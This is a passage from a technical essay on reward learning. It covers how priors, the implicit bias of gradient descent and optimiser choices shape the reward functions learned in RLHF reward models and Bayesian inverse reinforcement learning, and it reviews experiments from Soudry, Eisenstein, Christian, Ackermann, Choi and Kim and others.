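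Moon and Schorfheide use their approximation to compare Bayesian credible sets with frequentist confidence sets. With the independent normal priors and unlimited data, a 95% credible interval for d runs from −2.8 to 2.8, even though values outside it fit the data just as well. A frequentist confidence set for d would also have to include those values, since any of them could be the true one. Some Bayesians have therefore tried to infer the whole set of parameters that fit the data, which makes their conclusions less dependent on the prior. In the example, that set is the line a + b = 2, which does not determine whether the new answer is better or worse than the typical one.

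### What gradient descent selects

Training a reward model without specifying a prior still produces a single set of weights. The usual training method is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the example, each pair differs by one unit of accuracy and one unit of length, so the loss has the same slope in a as in b. If the weights start at (0, 0), they rise together until they reach (1, 1).

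This is the same result as with the squared penalty, although the loss contains no penalty. Machine-learning researchers call this effect *implicit regularisation*. In a well-known example from linear regression, when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) recounts this example.

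The starting point matters as much as the prior did. From (0, 1), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 1.5), which gives the new answer a score of 4. Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference b − a stays at its initial value of 1, however many comparisons there are. Bayesian updating with the independent normal priors also changed the sum but not the difference.

The unit of length and the choice of optimiser also affect which reward function is selected. With units of 50 words, the loss is twice as steep in the length weight, and gradient descent from zero ends at the same point as the squared penalty, (0.4, 1.6) in the original units. *Adam*, a popular variant, adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. It would raise both weights equally despite the difference in slope and end at about (0.67, 1.33) in the original units, for a score of 3.3.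 Soudry and colleagues emphasise that their results are specific to gradient descent and that switching to Adam changes the implicit bias.

The architecture can affect which reward function training produces, even if it leaves the set of possible reward functions unchanged. Suppose the network computes the length weight as a product of two numbers, b = p·q, and both start at 0.1, while a starts at 0. The network can still represent any pair (a, b). But changing either p or q has little effect on the reward while the other is small, so b grows slowly at first. With very small steps, a rises to about 1.7 by the time the sum a + b reaches 2, and b is only 0.3. With the same data and optimiser as before, the new answer now scores −0.8, and the reward model ranks it below the typical one.

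*Weight decay*, a more deliberate choice, shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. Training on the comparisons doesn't change the difference b − a, so decay gradually removes it, and gradient descent from any starting point eventually approaches equal weights, though this can take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, ten thousand steps remove about 0.1% of the difference. Researchers also often use *low-rank adaptation*, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. Weight decay then shrinks the correction, which pulls the reward model back towards the pretrained model.

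### When the model can order every pair correctly

If some set of weights scores every winner above its loser, the data are *separable*. Such weights have no best size, but their direction (the ratios between them) can still converge. Soudry and colleagues worked out the limit.

Let x be the winner's features minus the loser's in a given pair, so that the reward gap is w·x, the sum of each weight times the corresponding difference. The *margin* of a set of weights is the smallest reward gap in the training data after scaling the weights to a fixed length. To find the weights with the largest margin, minimise the sum of their squares subject to

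w·x ≥ 1 for every pair.

Call the solution ŵ. For the Bradley–Terry loss and a small enough step size, Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t, and for almost all datasets stays bounded. The direction of w(t) therefore approaches that of ŵ from any starting point. The reason is that once the reward gap in a pair is large, its pull on the weights is roughly proportional to exp(−gap). The pairs with the smallest gaps soon dominate the gradient, and they are the pairs that determine the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, compares the maximum margin to the smallest sum of squares in regression: each singles out one solution from the infinitely many that make no errors in training.

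Gradient descent can need very many steps to approach the limit. Suppose labelers never disagree, and the data contain 1,000 pairs in which the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, plus one pair in which the winner is one unit more accurate and half a unit shorter. The maximum-margin solution is (1, 0), which ignores length, and it would be the same with a million pairs of the first kind. Gradient descent takes the following path when it starts from zero and uses steps of size 0.001 on the summed loss.

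| Steps | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Score of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 100 million | 14.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 billion | 19.1 | 5.1 | −3.9 |

The new answer's score changes sign after about 200 million steps. By the first row, the average loss per pair has already fallen to about one millionth, so anyone using the loss to decide when to stop training would have stopped long before the sign changed. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss typically falls in proportion to 1/t, while the direction approaches its limit only about as fast as 1/log t. They offer this as one reason a model's predictions can improve long after its training errors have disappeared.

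*Early stopping* therefore also affects which reward function is learned, and reward model training usually stops early. InstructGPT's developers trained their reward model for a single pass through the data. After one pass, the weights may still depend heavily on their initial values, so the maximum-margin theorem does not reliably predict the result.

The theorem also covers only simple models. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended it to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses that flatten out too slowly. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li proved a similar result in 2020 for networks where multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. In their experiments with small image classifiers, the margin kept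 growing after the networks classified every training image correctly. Reward models built on large language models are far from these settings.

A large margin also doesn't guarantee that the reward function is right. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that only some of the directions that fit the training data generalise well, and that standard theorems give good guarantees for large margins. But those guarantees apply to new examples drawn in the same way as the training data. In the accuracy-and-length example, those would be more pairs in which the better answer is also longer, and all the candidates predict those pairs equally well.

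### Equally accurate models with different rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models differ when they fit the data equally well. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on human comparisons, using different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each task.

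On held-out comparisons, the models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones matched the human choice 71.4% of the time for summaries and 69.2% for a chatbot's answers, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The researchers then had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and selected the response that each reward model scored highest. For two reward models with different pretraining seeds, the selected responses differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

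Some of that disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. Comparing the scores is more informative. Any imperfect reward model will tend to overrate the response it scores highest, because that response ranks first partly due to errors that raise its score. Models that shared the same pretraining seed also scored that response higher than models with other seeds did, which suggests that some of the errors come from pretraining. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

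As Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy on one of the reward models, the models disagreed more about how to rank its summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and between models with different pretraining seeds. The policy was moving towards responses for which the comparisons gave little guidance.

Before combining the scores of different models, the researchers had to remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which they did with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. (Researchers can also use disagreement between models to make a policy more cautious.)

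Agreement between the models did not prove that they were right, however. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the human data were formatted as lists, so the labels gave no clear sign that labelers preferred lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists with three of the five individual reward models, and also with the average of all five. On the summarisation task, the summaries became about twice as long, although labelers had preferred only slightly longer ones. The models shared an architecture, a training method and a source of text, all of which can lead them to the same wrong reward function. In the accuracy-and-length example, five runs of gradient descent from zero would all reach (1, 1), even if labelers cared only about accuracy.

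### What a reward model inherits

The T5 copies differed only by chance. Widely used reward models start from language models that companies have trained on different data, and these reward models differ more systematically. In 2025, Brian Christian and his colleagues had ten leading reward models score every *token* (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to a question. The choice of base model, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the models' token rankings differed. One developer had trained reward models on both bases with the same preference data. When these models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom".

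Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the test with 54 versions of such questions. They used a list of words that psychologists associate with either individual achievement ("success", "skills") or relationships ("friends", "family"). In answers to positive questions, Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no achievement words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for Llama.

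The same pattern appears in the language models before any reward training. To measure it, Christian and colleagues turned the formula for the optimal RLHF policy around. If π is the policy that results from training π₀ on a reward function r, then

r(x, y) = λ·log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x).

This gives a reward function for any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. The researchers treated Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, and weighted each score by the token's average probability so that tokens neither model would produce didn't distort the ranking. For the smallest pair of models they examined in detail, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. Across 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

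To find out whether preference data remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank over roughly the first third of training and then stayed the same. When they varied the amount of data, it took around 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the difference. Even that was not enough to bring a third base model, Qwen, into line with the other two. A pair of reward models from another research group still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

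These results fit the idea that gradient descent keeps whatever the data don't correct. Ordinary preference datasets contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model's ranking has a good chance of surviving. But the gap narrowed, so the comparisons did carry some information about that question, directly or through features it shares with other questions. By contrast, in the accuracy-and-length example, extra data would not have changed the difference between the weights.

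The experiments show that two developers can use the same comparison data and the same loss and still end up with reward functions that favour different values if they start from different language models. The experiments mostly concern one-word answers, and the controlled runs used small models from 2024. Llama and Gemma also differ in size, architecture and training text, so the experiments don't show which of these differences matters most.

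### Errors that appear as the policy moves

In the cases so far, several reward functions fit the data equally well. A reward model can also go wrong when none of the functions it can represent is exactly right. Training then selects the function with the smallest errors on the responses that labelers compared, but that function may have much larger errors on other responses.

Suppose the true reward of an answer depends only on its length ℓ and equals 4ℓ − ℓ², so answers get better up to two units and worse after that. The reward model can only represent a straight line. If labelers compare answers of length 0 and 1, the true gap is 3, so the best line has a slope of 3. The best slope is −3 if they compare answers of length 3 and 4 instead, because the true reward falls by 3 between those lengths. A reward model trained on the short answers gives an answer of length 4 a reward of 12, but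 its true reward is 0. Adding more comparisons of short answers would only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute this to the usual order of steps in RLHF. Labelers compare responses from the initial policy, and reinforcement learning then changes the policy. Let θ₁ be the reward model weights with the lowest expected loss on the initial policy's responses, and θ₂ the weights with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's responses. By definition, θ₁ has at least as high an expected loss as θ₂ on the current policy's responses, and in general the two losses are equal only at the start of training. Even unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's responses lead to θ₁, so RLHF may never find the best policy.

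Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. A pair of responses, y and y′, counts in proportion to

[π(y | x)·π(y′ | x)] / [π₁(y | x)·π₁(y′ | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ the initial one. If both responses have become three times as likely, for example, the pair counts nine times as much. In theory, this makes the old data representative of the current policy without any new labels.

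Ackermann and colleagues tested the method using a large existing reward model, in place of human labelers, to choose between responses and judge the final policies. On a summarisation task with a language model of 1 billion parameters, standard RLHF produced summaries that beat human-written references 62.9% of the time. Two rounds of retraining the RLHF reward model raised this to 73.6%. Both figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was used for both choosing and judging instead, retraining raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

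It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. Very unequal weights make an estimate unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. At each retraining they also reset the reference policy of the KL penalty to the current policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a separate experiment with one run per method, resetting the reference policy alone raised the share of wins from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining gain of about four points is not much larger than the variation between runs. Simply weakening the ordinary KL penalty also improved the results, but by less than the full method.

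Reweighting can't resolve an ambiguity that is present in every comparison. In the accuracy-and-length example, each pair has a reward gap of a + b, so any weighting of the pairs gives the same line, a + b = 2. Labels for the policy's new responses would determine a and b. If labelers chose the long, inaccurate answer over the typical one 12% of the time, then −a + 3b would be about −2, and together with a + b = 2 this gives a = 2 and b = 0. If they chose it 88% of the time, both weights would be 1. Ackermann and colleagues mention collecting such comparisons as an alternative to their method, but consider it too costly and slow to repeat as the policy changes.

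## How much did the prior matter in learning from demonstrations?

Researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations were choosing priors explicitly long before RLHF. Demonstrations usually leave more of the reward function undetermined than comparisons do, so the prior has more influence on the result. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) inferred a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single best one, and suggested different priors for different kinds of task. Only a few experiments since then have varied the prior alone.

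### A Bayesian model of a demonstrator

The data are a list of states and the action that the demonstrator took in each. Let Q*(s, a; R) be the total discounted reward that someone can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if R is the reward function. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational in these totals:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(s, a′; R)), with the sum running over every action a′.

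Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, so they can multiply the probabilities of the individual actions. They then use Bayes' rule to combine the product with a prior over the reward function R. The demonstrations don't have to cover every state, and the demonstrator may make mistakes.

The robot that can reach the kitchen directly or through a corridor is an example of how much the prior can matter. Suppose we know that the corridor route has a reward of 2 and that β is 1, and a person steers the robot through the corridor in all five demonstrations. If d is the reward for the direct route, the likelihood is σ(2 − d)⁵. This keeps rising as d falls, so d has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

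| Prior for d | MAP estimate of d |
|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | −10 |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 | −0.41 |
| Laplace with mean 0 and scale 1 | 0 |

All three estimates account for the five trips. But suppose the true value of d is 1, someone blocks the corridor, and the only remaining alternative to the direct route is worth −3. With the estimate from the uniform prior, the robot takes the alternative and loses 4 points. With either of the other estimates, it correctly takes the direct route.

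The likelihood in Ramachandran and Amir's original paper is flawed because their calculations treat its denominator as a constant, although it depends on R. As a result, adding 5 to every reward appears to make any demonstration more probable, when it actually leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* describes their formula as ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Later versions keep the denominator.

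### Which prior for which task?

Following the principle of maximum entropy, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed when they have no other information. The shape of that distribution should depend on the task.

| Prior | Density | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant between −R_max and R_max | Nothing known except the range |
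| Gaussian | ∝ exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation | Most states have negligible rewards |
| Laplace | ∝ exp(−\|r\|/b), where b sets the scale | Most states have negligible rewards |
| Beta | ∝ 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/R_max | Planning tasks, with low rewards in most states and high ones at a few goals |
| Ising | ∝ exp(−J·Σ R(s)R(s′) − H·Σ R(s)), where the first sum runs over neighbouring states | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

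Someone who doesn't want to choose a range can also use a constant density over all real numbers, which is the improper prior from the earlier sections. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak at zero and a longer tail than the Gaussian, so it suits a task with a few large rewards among many tiny ones.

The Beta prior has the same shape as Jeffreys' prior for a choice probability, with peaks at both ends. Its symmetry doesn't quite suit its purpose, because a task with a single goal needs a lopsided Beta distribution. The symmetric prior puts 20% of its probability on the top tenth of the range and 20% on the bottom tenth, so it implies that about 20 rooms in a 100-room building are nearly as good as possible.

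The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets and doesn't assume that the rewards of different states are independent. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact are neighbours, and they often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. With the signs in the table, a negative J makes neighbours more likely to have similar rewards. If each reward is either +1 or −1, H is 0 and J is −1, two states whose only neighbours are each other have the same reward 88% of the time.

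To test this, Ramachandran and Amir filled dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior gave clearly smaller errors in the estimated rewards. This is good evidence for using knowledge of a task, because the researchers did not generate the rewards from the Ising prior. But they measured only the error in the rewards, not how well the resulting policies played, and more accurate rewards don't always lead to better play.

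"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used a uniform prior in its main experiments. It compared its method with Ng and Russell's on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The Bayesian method had smaller errors in both the rewards and the value of the policy, even though its prior did not match the distribution of the rewards. A well-chosen prior therefore can't explain the improvement. The two methods also differed in how they modelled the demonstrator's mistakes and how they arrived at a single answer.

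### Older algorithms as MAP estimates

Ng and Russell's algorithm predates the Bayesian model, but Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem that connects them. If we know the demonstrator's complete policy and it is optimal, the algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. They omit the proof for lack of space, but half of the equivalence is easy to see. Among the reward functions that make the policy optimal, Ng and Russell's algorithm maximises

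Σ [Q(s, chosen action) − Q(s, next-best action)] − c·Σ |R(s)|,

with both sums running over the states. The logarithm of a Laplace density is −|r|/b plus a constant, so the penalty is a log prior with b = 1/c.

The first sum has to act as the log-likelihood, but it matches less closely. With two actions, the Boltzmann formula gives the chosen action a log-probability of log σ(β·gap), where the gap is the difference in brackets. This log-probability rises with the gap but levels off at zero, while Ng and Russell's objective keeps rising in proportion to the gap. Whether the first sum matches the log-likelihood exactly depends on the form of the likelihood.

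*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended the idea to other algorithms. Most of these maximise a measure, f, of how well a reward function fits the demonstrations, and some add a term that favours certain reward functions. Choi and Kim use exp(β·f) as the likelihood and turn the extra term into a prior.

| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
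| Ng and Russell's, for sampled trajectories | The demonstrator's total reward minus the best possible total | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, or a squared version of it | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's smallest lead over the demonstrator on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | How closely the predicted choices match the observed ones, by squared error | Uniform |
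| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | The log-probability of the demonstrated trajectories | Uniform |

The first row is consistent with the Laplace theorem because they concern different algorithms by Ng and Russell. The theorem applies to their algorithm for a known policy, which includes the penalty on absolute rewards. The row describes their algorithm for sampled trajectories, which makes the reward a weighted sum of features and limits each weight to between −1 and 1. This algorithm has no penalty within those limits, so the matching prior is uniform over the allowed weights.

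Four of the five algorithms get a uniform prior only because they have no extra term. As with maximum likelihood, this doesn't show that their designers believed in a uniform prior. The maximum-entropy method starts from an ordinary likelihood. For the others, Choi and Kim used exp(β·f) to turn a score into something like a probability.

The table also shows that a prior can't make up for a poor measure of fit. In the first two rows, f can exceed zero only through sampling error, and the all-zero reward function reaches zero because it gives every policy the same total. With a uniform prior, this degenerate solution ties for best. A Gaussian prior centred on zero makes it the single best solution, because the prior density is highest there.

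### A test with the right prior

Choi and Kim then compared the uniform and Gaussian priors with the same likelihood. They used square grids in which an agent moves north, south, east or west, but 30% of its moves go in a random direction. They divided each grid into equal regions and gave each region one weight, which was the reward for every square in it. On the smaller grid, the number of weights ranged from 36, with 16 squares per region, to 576, with one square per region. An expert provided 10 trajectories of 50 steps.

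The next table gives averages over 10 sets of demonstrations. Every estimate uses MAP estimation with the Boltzmann likelihood. The weight error is the distance between the estimated and true weights. The value loss is how much less reward the best policy for the estimated weights earns than the expert's policy.

| Grid | Weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Value loss, uniform | Value loss, Gaussian |
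|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

With 576 weights, the Gaussian prior cut the weight error by more than four-fifths and the value loss by more than half. The expert had shown only 500 actions, fewer than the number of weights, so the demonstrations alone couldn't determine much about the weights. With 36 weights, the Gaussian prior again cut the weight error by about four-fifths, but the policy was no better. The difference in value loss, 0.13 versus 0.16, is too small in an average of 10 runs to show that the Gaussian prior made the policy worse.

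The number of weights is only part of the explanation, since the Gaussian prior cut the value loss by three-quarters with 64 weights on the larger grid. The measure of fit also mattered. With policy matching, the results resembled those in the table. The Gaussian prior raised the value loss from 0.15 to 0.17 with 36 weights and lowered it from 0.51 to 0.37 with 576. With the maximum-entropy likelihood, it lowered the loss in both cases, from 0.33 to 0.19 with 36 weights and from 0.60 to 0.42 with 576.

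The test was as favourable to the Gaussian prior as it could be, because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from that same distribution, which they call the "true" prior. Its centre, spread and shape were all correct, which nobody could arrange when inferring an actual person's reward function. The experiment doesn't show how a Gaussian prior would have done if it had the wrong spread or favoured the wrong squares.

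The weight errors are also less impressive than they look. Doubling every weight changes no optimal policy, but it can change the weight error a great deal. Ignoring the demonstrations and setting every weight to zero would give an error equal to the length of the true weight vector. Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance of the true weights, which would make that length 7.6 for 576 weights and 10.1 for 1,024. But 0.1 was probably the standard deviation, which would make the lengths about 2.4 and 3.2, almost exactly the errors in the table. Maximum margin planning had a weight error of 2.38 with 576 weights and a value loss of 13.72, which looks much more like an estimate close to zero than an accurate one. Most of the drop in weight error may therefore come from shrinking the weights. The value loss is better evidence that the Gaussian prior helped, because all-zero weights would give no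 guidance about where to go.

### When maximum likelihood did best

A year later, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) compared maximum likelihood with policy matching and MWAL in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that grids with random rewards, a common test, have too little structure, because an algorithm can do well just by finding the goal. They instead used one grid with a narrow passage beside a pit and another with a path to follow. All three methods came close to the expert on both grids when they used the full gradient, with maximum likelihood slightly ahead in the narrow passage.

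The gap was much larger in a sailing simulator, where the agent has to reach a goal quickly in changing wind.

| Method | Total reward (expert: −11.76) | States with the expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 94% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | 91% |
| MWAL | −15,440 | 84% |

Most of the lost reward came from a few wrong actions. Sailing into the wind had a weight of −100,000, while the other five weights were between −1 and −4, so a policy could agree with the expert almost everywhere and still do very badly.

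This result doesn't contradict Choi and Kim's. Their table lists both of the losing methods with a uniform prior, so the 2012 comparison tested three measures of fit and no informative prior. The researchers also required the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which fixes their scale and rules out the all-zero solution. They estimated six sailing weights from 5,120 trajectories. With that much data, most reasonable priors would have made little difference to any weight that the demonstrations could determine.

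### Priors that connect one state with another

A prior with independent rewards gives no guidance about states that look like the ones in the demonstrations. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a prior under which states with similar features have similar rewards. A *Gaussian process* gives the rewards of any set of states a joint normal distribution. In their basic version, the covariance between states with features x and x′ is

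k(x, x′) = v·exp(−½·Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

apart from a small correction for noise. Here v is the variance of a single reward, and cᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If the only feature has a relevance of 1, two states that differ by 1 have a correlation of 0.61, and two that differ by 3 have a correlation of 0.01. A feature with a relevance of 0 has no effect.

Levine and colleagues learn the relevances from the demonstrations along with the rewards, so the prior partly depends on the demonstrations. The relevances then need a prior of their own. Without one, the objective can grow to infinity as the rewards and all the relevances shrink to zero, much as the likelihood has no maximum when one response wins every comparison. They add one penalty to prevent this and another to keep the number of relevant features small.

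The experiments used grids with randomly placed coloured objects. The true reward was negative near one colour, positive near both that colour and a second one, and unaffected by the other colours. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the Gaussian process learned rewards that led to policies as good as those for the true rewards. It also did well on new grids with the objects rearranged. The maximum-entropy method, which makes the reward a weighted sum of features, did worse. Adding a Laplace prior improved its results, but no prior over the weights could make a weighted sum represent this reward, because the effect of one colour depends on another.

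In a driving simulator, the task was to drive fast except near police vehicles. The Gaussian process did only slightly better than the older methods on its training highways when the features were discrete, but much better on new highways. This fits the earlier point that ambiguity often does no harm until the environment changes. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums. They expect the maximum-entropy method to do about as well when someone already has features that add up to the right reward.

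### Priors that connect one person or task with another

*Hierarchical* priors share information between several demonstrators. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each person or task has its own reward function, drawn from a common distribution. That distribution is also unknown, so it has its own prior, and every demonstration helps to estimate it.

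Suppose that people's weights for tidiness have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and that one person's demonstrations alone give an estimate of 6. If that estimate has an error variance of 4, combining it with the prior gives 2.8. If the person has provided many more demonstrations and the error variance is 0.1, the combined estimate is 5.6. The prior matters most for people with little data, and its mean comes from other people's behaviour.

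Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also consider the Boltzmann formula awkward to justify and offer an alternative. They put a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one. For each possible shortfall, they still use a uniform distribution, but only over the reward functions under which the policy comes at least that close to optimal. In the robot example, suppose the reward for the direct route is uniform between 0 and 10 and a person always takes the corridor, worth 2. If the shortfall has an exponential prior with a mean of 1, the probability that the direct route is better falls from 80% to about 28%.

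Other researchers learn the prior from earlier tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to have good starting weights. For each practice task, they take a small number of gradient steps on a few demonstrations and check how probable other demonstrations of the same task are under the resulting reward function. They then adjust the starting weights to make those held-out demonstrations more probable. In formula form, they choose the starting weights w to minimise

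Σ L_test(w − η·∇L_train(w)),

where the sum runs over the practice tasks, η is the step size, and L is the negative log-likelihood.

The starting point of gradient descent thus serves as a prior in Xu and colleagues' method, as it did in the accuracy-and-length example. They report that the method learned rewards from raw images in two domains with substantially less data than existing methods needed. The method relies on the new task coming from the same distribution as the practice tasks. A household robot that has practised only in homes without children would start with a poor prior for a home with children. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) describes a method with the same aim, which uses hidden variables to describe the task and is meant to adapt from a single demonstration.

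### Why the uniform prior survived

Despite these alternatives, many papers kept a uniform prior or left the prior out. One reason is that a uniform prior is the obvious default when only the range of the rewards is known, and Choi and Kim recommend it for that case. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* also used a uniform prior for each reward, with a separate prior on the policy that covered only the demonstrator's reliability. In simulations, its basic method found better policies than the demonstrator's and outperformed Ramachandran and Amir's method. The paper attributes the older method's weak results to a "very restrictive prior", but no experiment changed only the prior to test this.

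A uniform prior also made computation easier. Bayesian methods of that period explored the posterior by taking random steps from one reward function to another, and the probability of accepting a step depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities. A uniform prior cancels out of this ratio. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed to sample accurately grows only with the square of the number of states.

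But the theorem requires the range of rewards to shrink as the number of states grows. They reply that the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but the likelihood uses the small rewards. With 1,000 states, rewards between −0.001 and 0.001, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, a demonstrator choosing between two actions would pick the better one barely more than half the time, so the demonstrations would contain almost no information about the rewards. Raising β to compensate removes the guarantee of fast sampling.

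In many papers the choice of features also served as part of the prior. Xu and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features already encodes strong assumptions about which aspects of the task matter. For example, a uniform prior over the weights of six sailing features rules out any reward that depends on the colour of the boat. That kind of prior was often enough, but it was no longer available once neural networks began to learn rewards from raw images.

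### Variational methods and several kinds of feedback

The older sampling methods also became too slow with neural networks, because they must recompute the best policy for many of the reward functions they visit. *Variational inference* avoids this by choosing a simple family of distributions and training a network to find the member closest to the posterior. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to AVRIL, a 2021 method for demonstrations that other researchers extended to reward models for language models in 2025. Their method combines demonstrations, pairwise comparisons, ratings and *stops*, in which a person interrupts an agent that is doing badly. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, and all four likelihoods depend on the same reward function.

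For every state and action, a network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. Training maximises

E[log P(D | R)] − λ·KL(q ‖ p),

together with a term that keeps the rewards consistent with the estimated long-run values. Here q is the network's distribution, p is the prior, and KL measures how far q is from p. This λ is separate from the strength of the KL penalty on a policy in RLHF. The prior gives every reward an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

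A uniform prior would not work with this set-up. A normal distribution always puts some probability outside any fixed range, so its KL divergence from a uniform prior on that range is infinite. A flat prior over the whole line also fails, because the normal distribution's variance could grow without limit wherever the feedback gave no information. The move to normal priors therefore followed from the method of computation, regardless of what anyone believed about rewards.

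Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. With all four types of feedback, the scores ranged from 93.5 to 100 across six environments, while each type alone scored below 60 in at least one of them. On grid worlds, their method matched or beat a sampling method and ran about 30 times faster.

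Part of the advantage of combining feedback types came from having more feedback in total. When the researchers divided a fixed number of samples among the types, a single informative type often did better than the combination on the grid worlds. In the grid world with sparse rewards, comparisons alone scored 70.0 and all four types together scored 52.9, with standard errors above 10 points.

The method also depended heavily on the likelihood for demonstrations. In two of the grid worlds, the researchers made one type of feedback much less reliable than the model assumed. With all four types in use, the policy kept at least 90% of its score when the unreliable type was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% in one grid world and 50% in the other when it was demonstrations.

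These experiments all used the same normal prior, but the researchers tuned its strength, λ, between 0.001 and 2. They report that performance is stable over a broad range. By Bayes' rule, λ should be 1. If q could take any shape, setting λ to 0.001 would have the same effect as repeating every piece of feedback 1,000 times, which leaves the prior almost no influence except where the feedback gives no information. In the tests with a fixed number of samples, they chose λ and the other settings by how well the final policies scored on the true reward. Someone inferring an unknown reward function can't choose them this way.

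## What do explicit priors and penalties change in language-model training?

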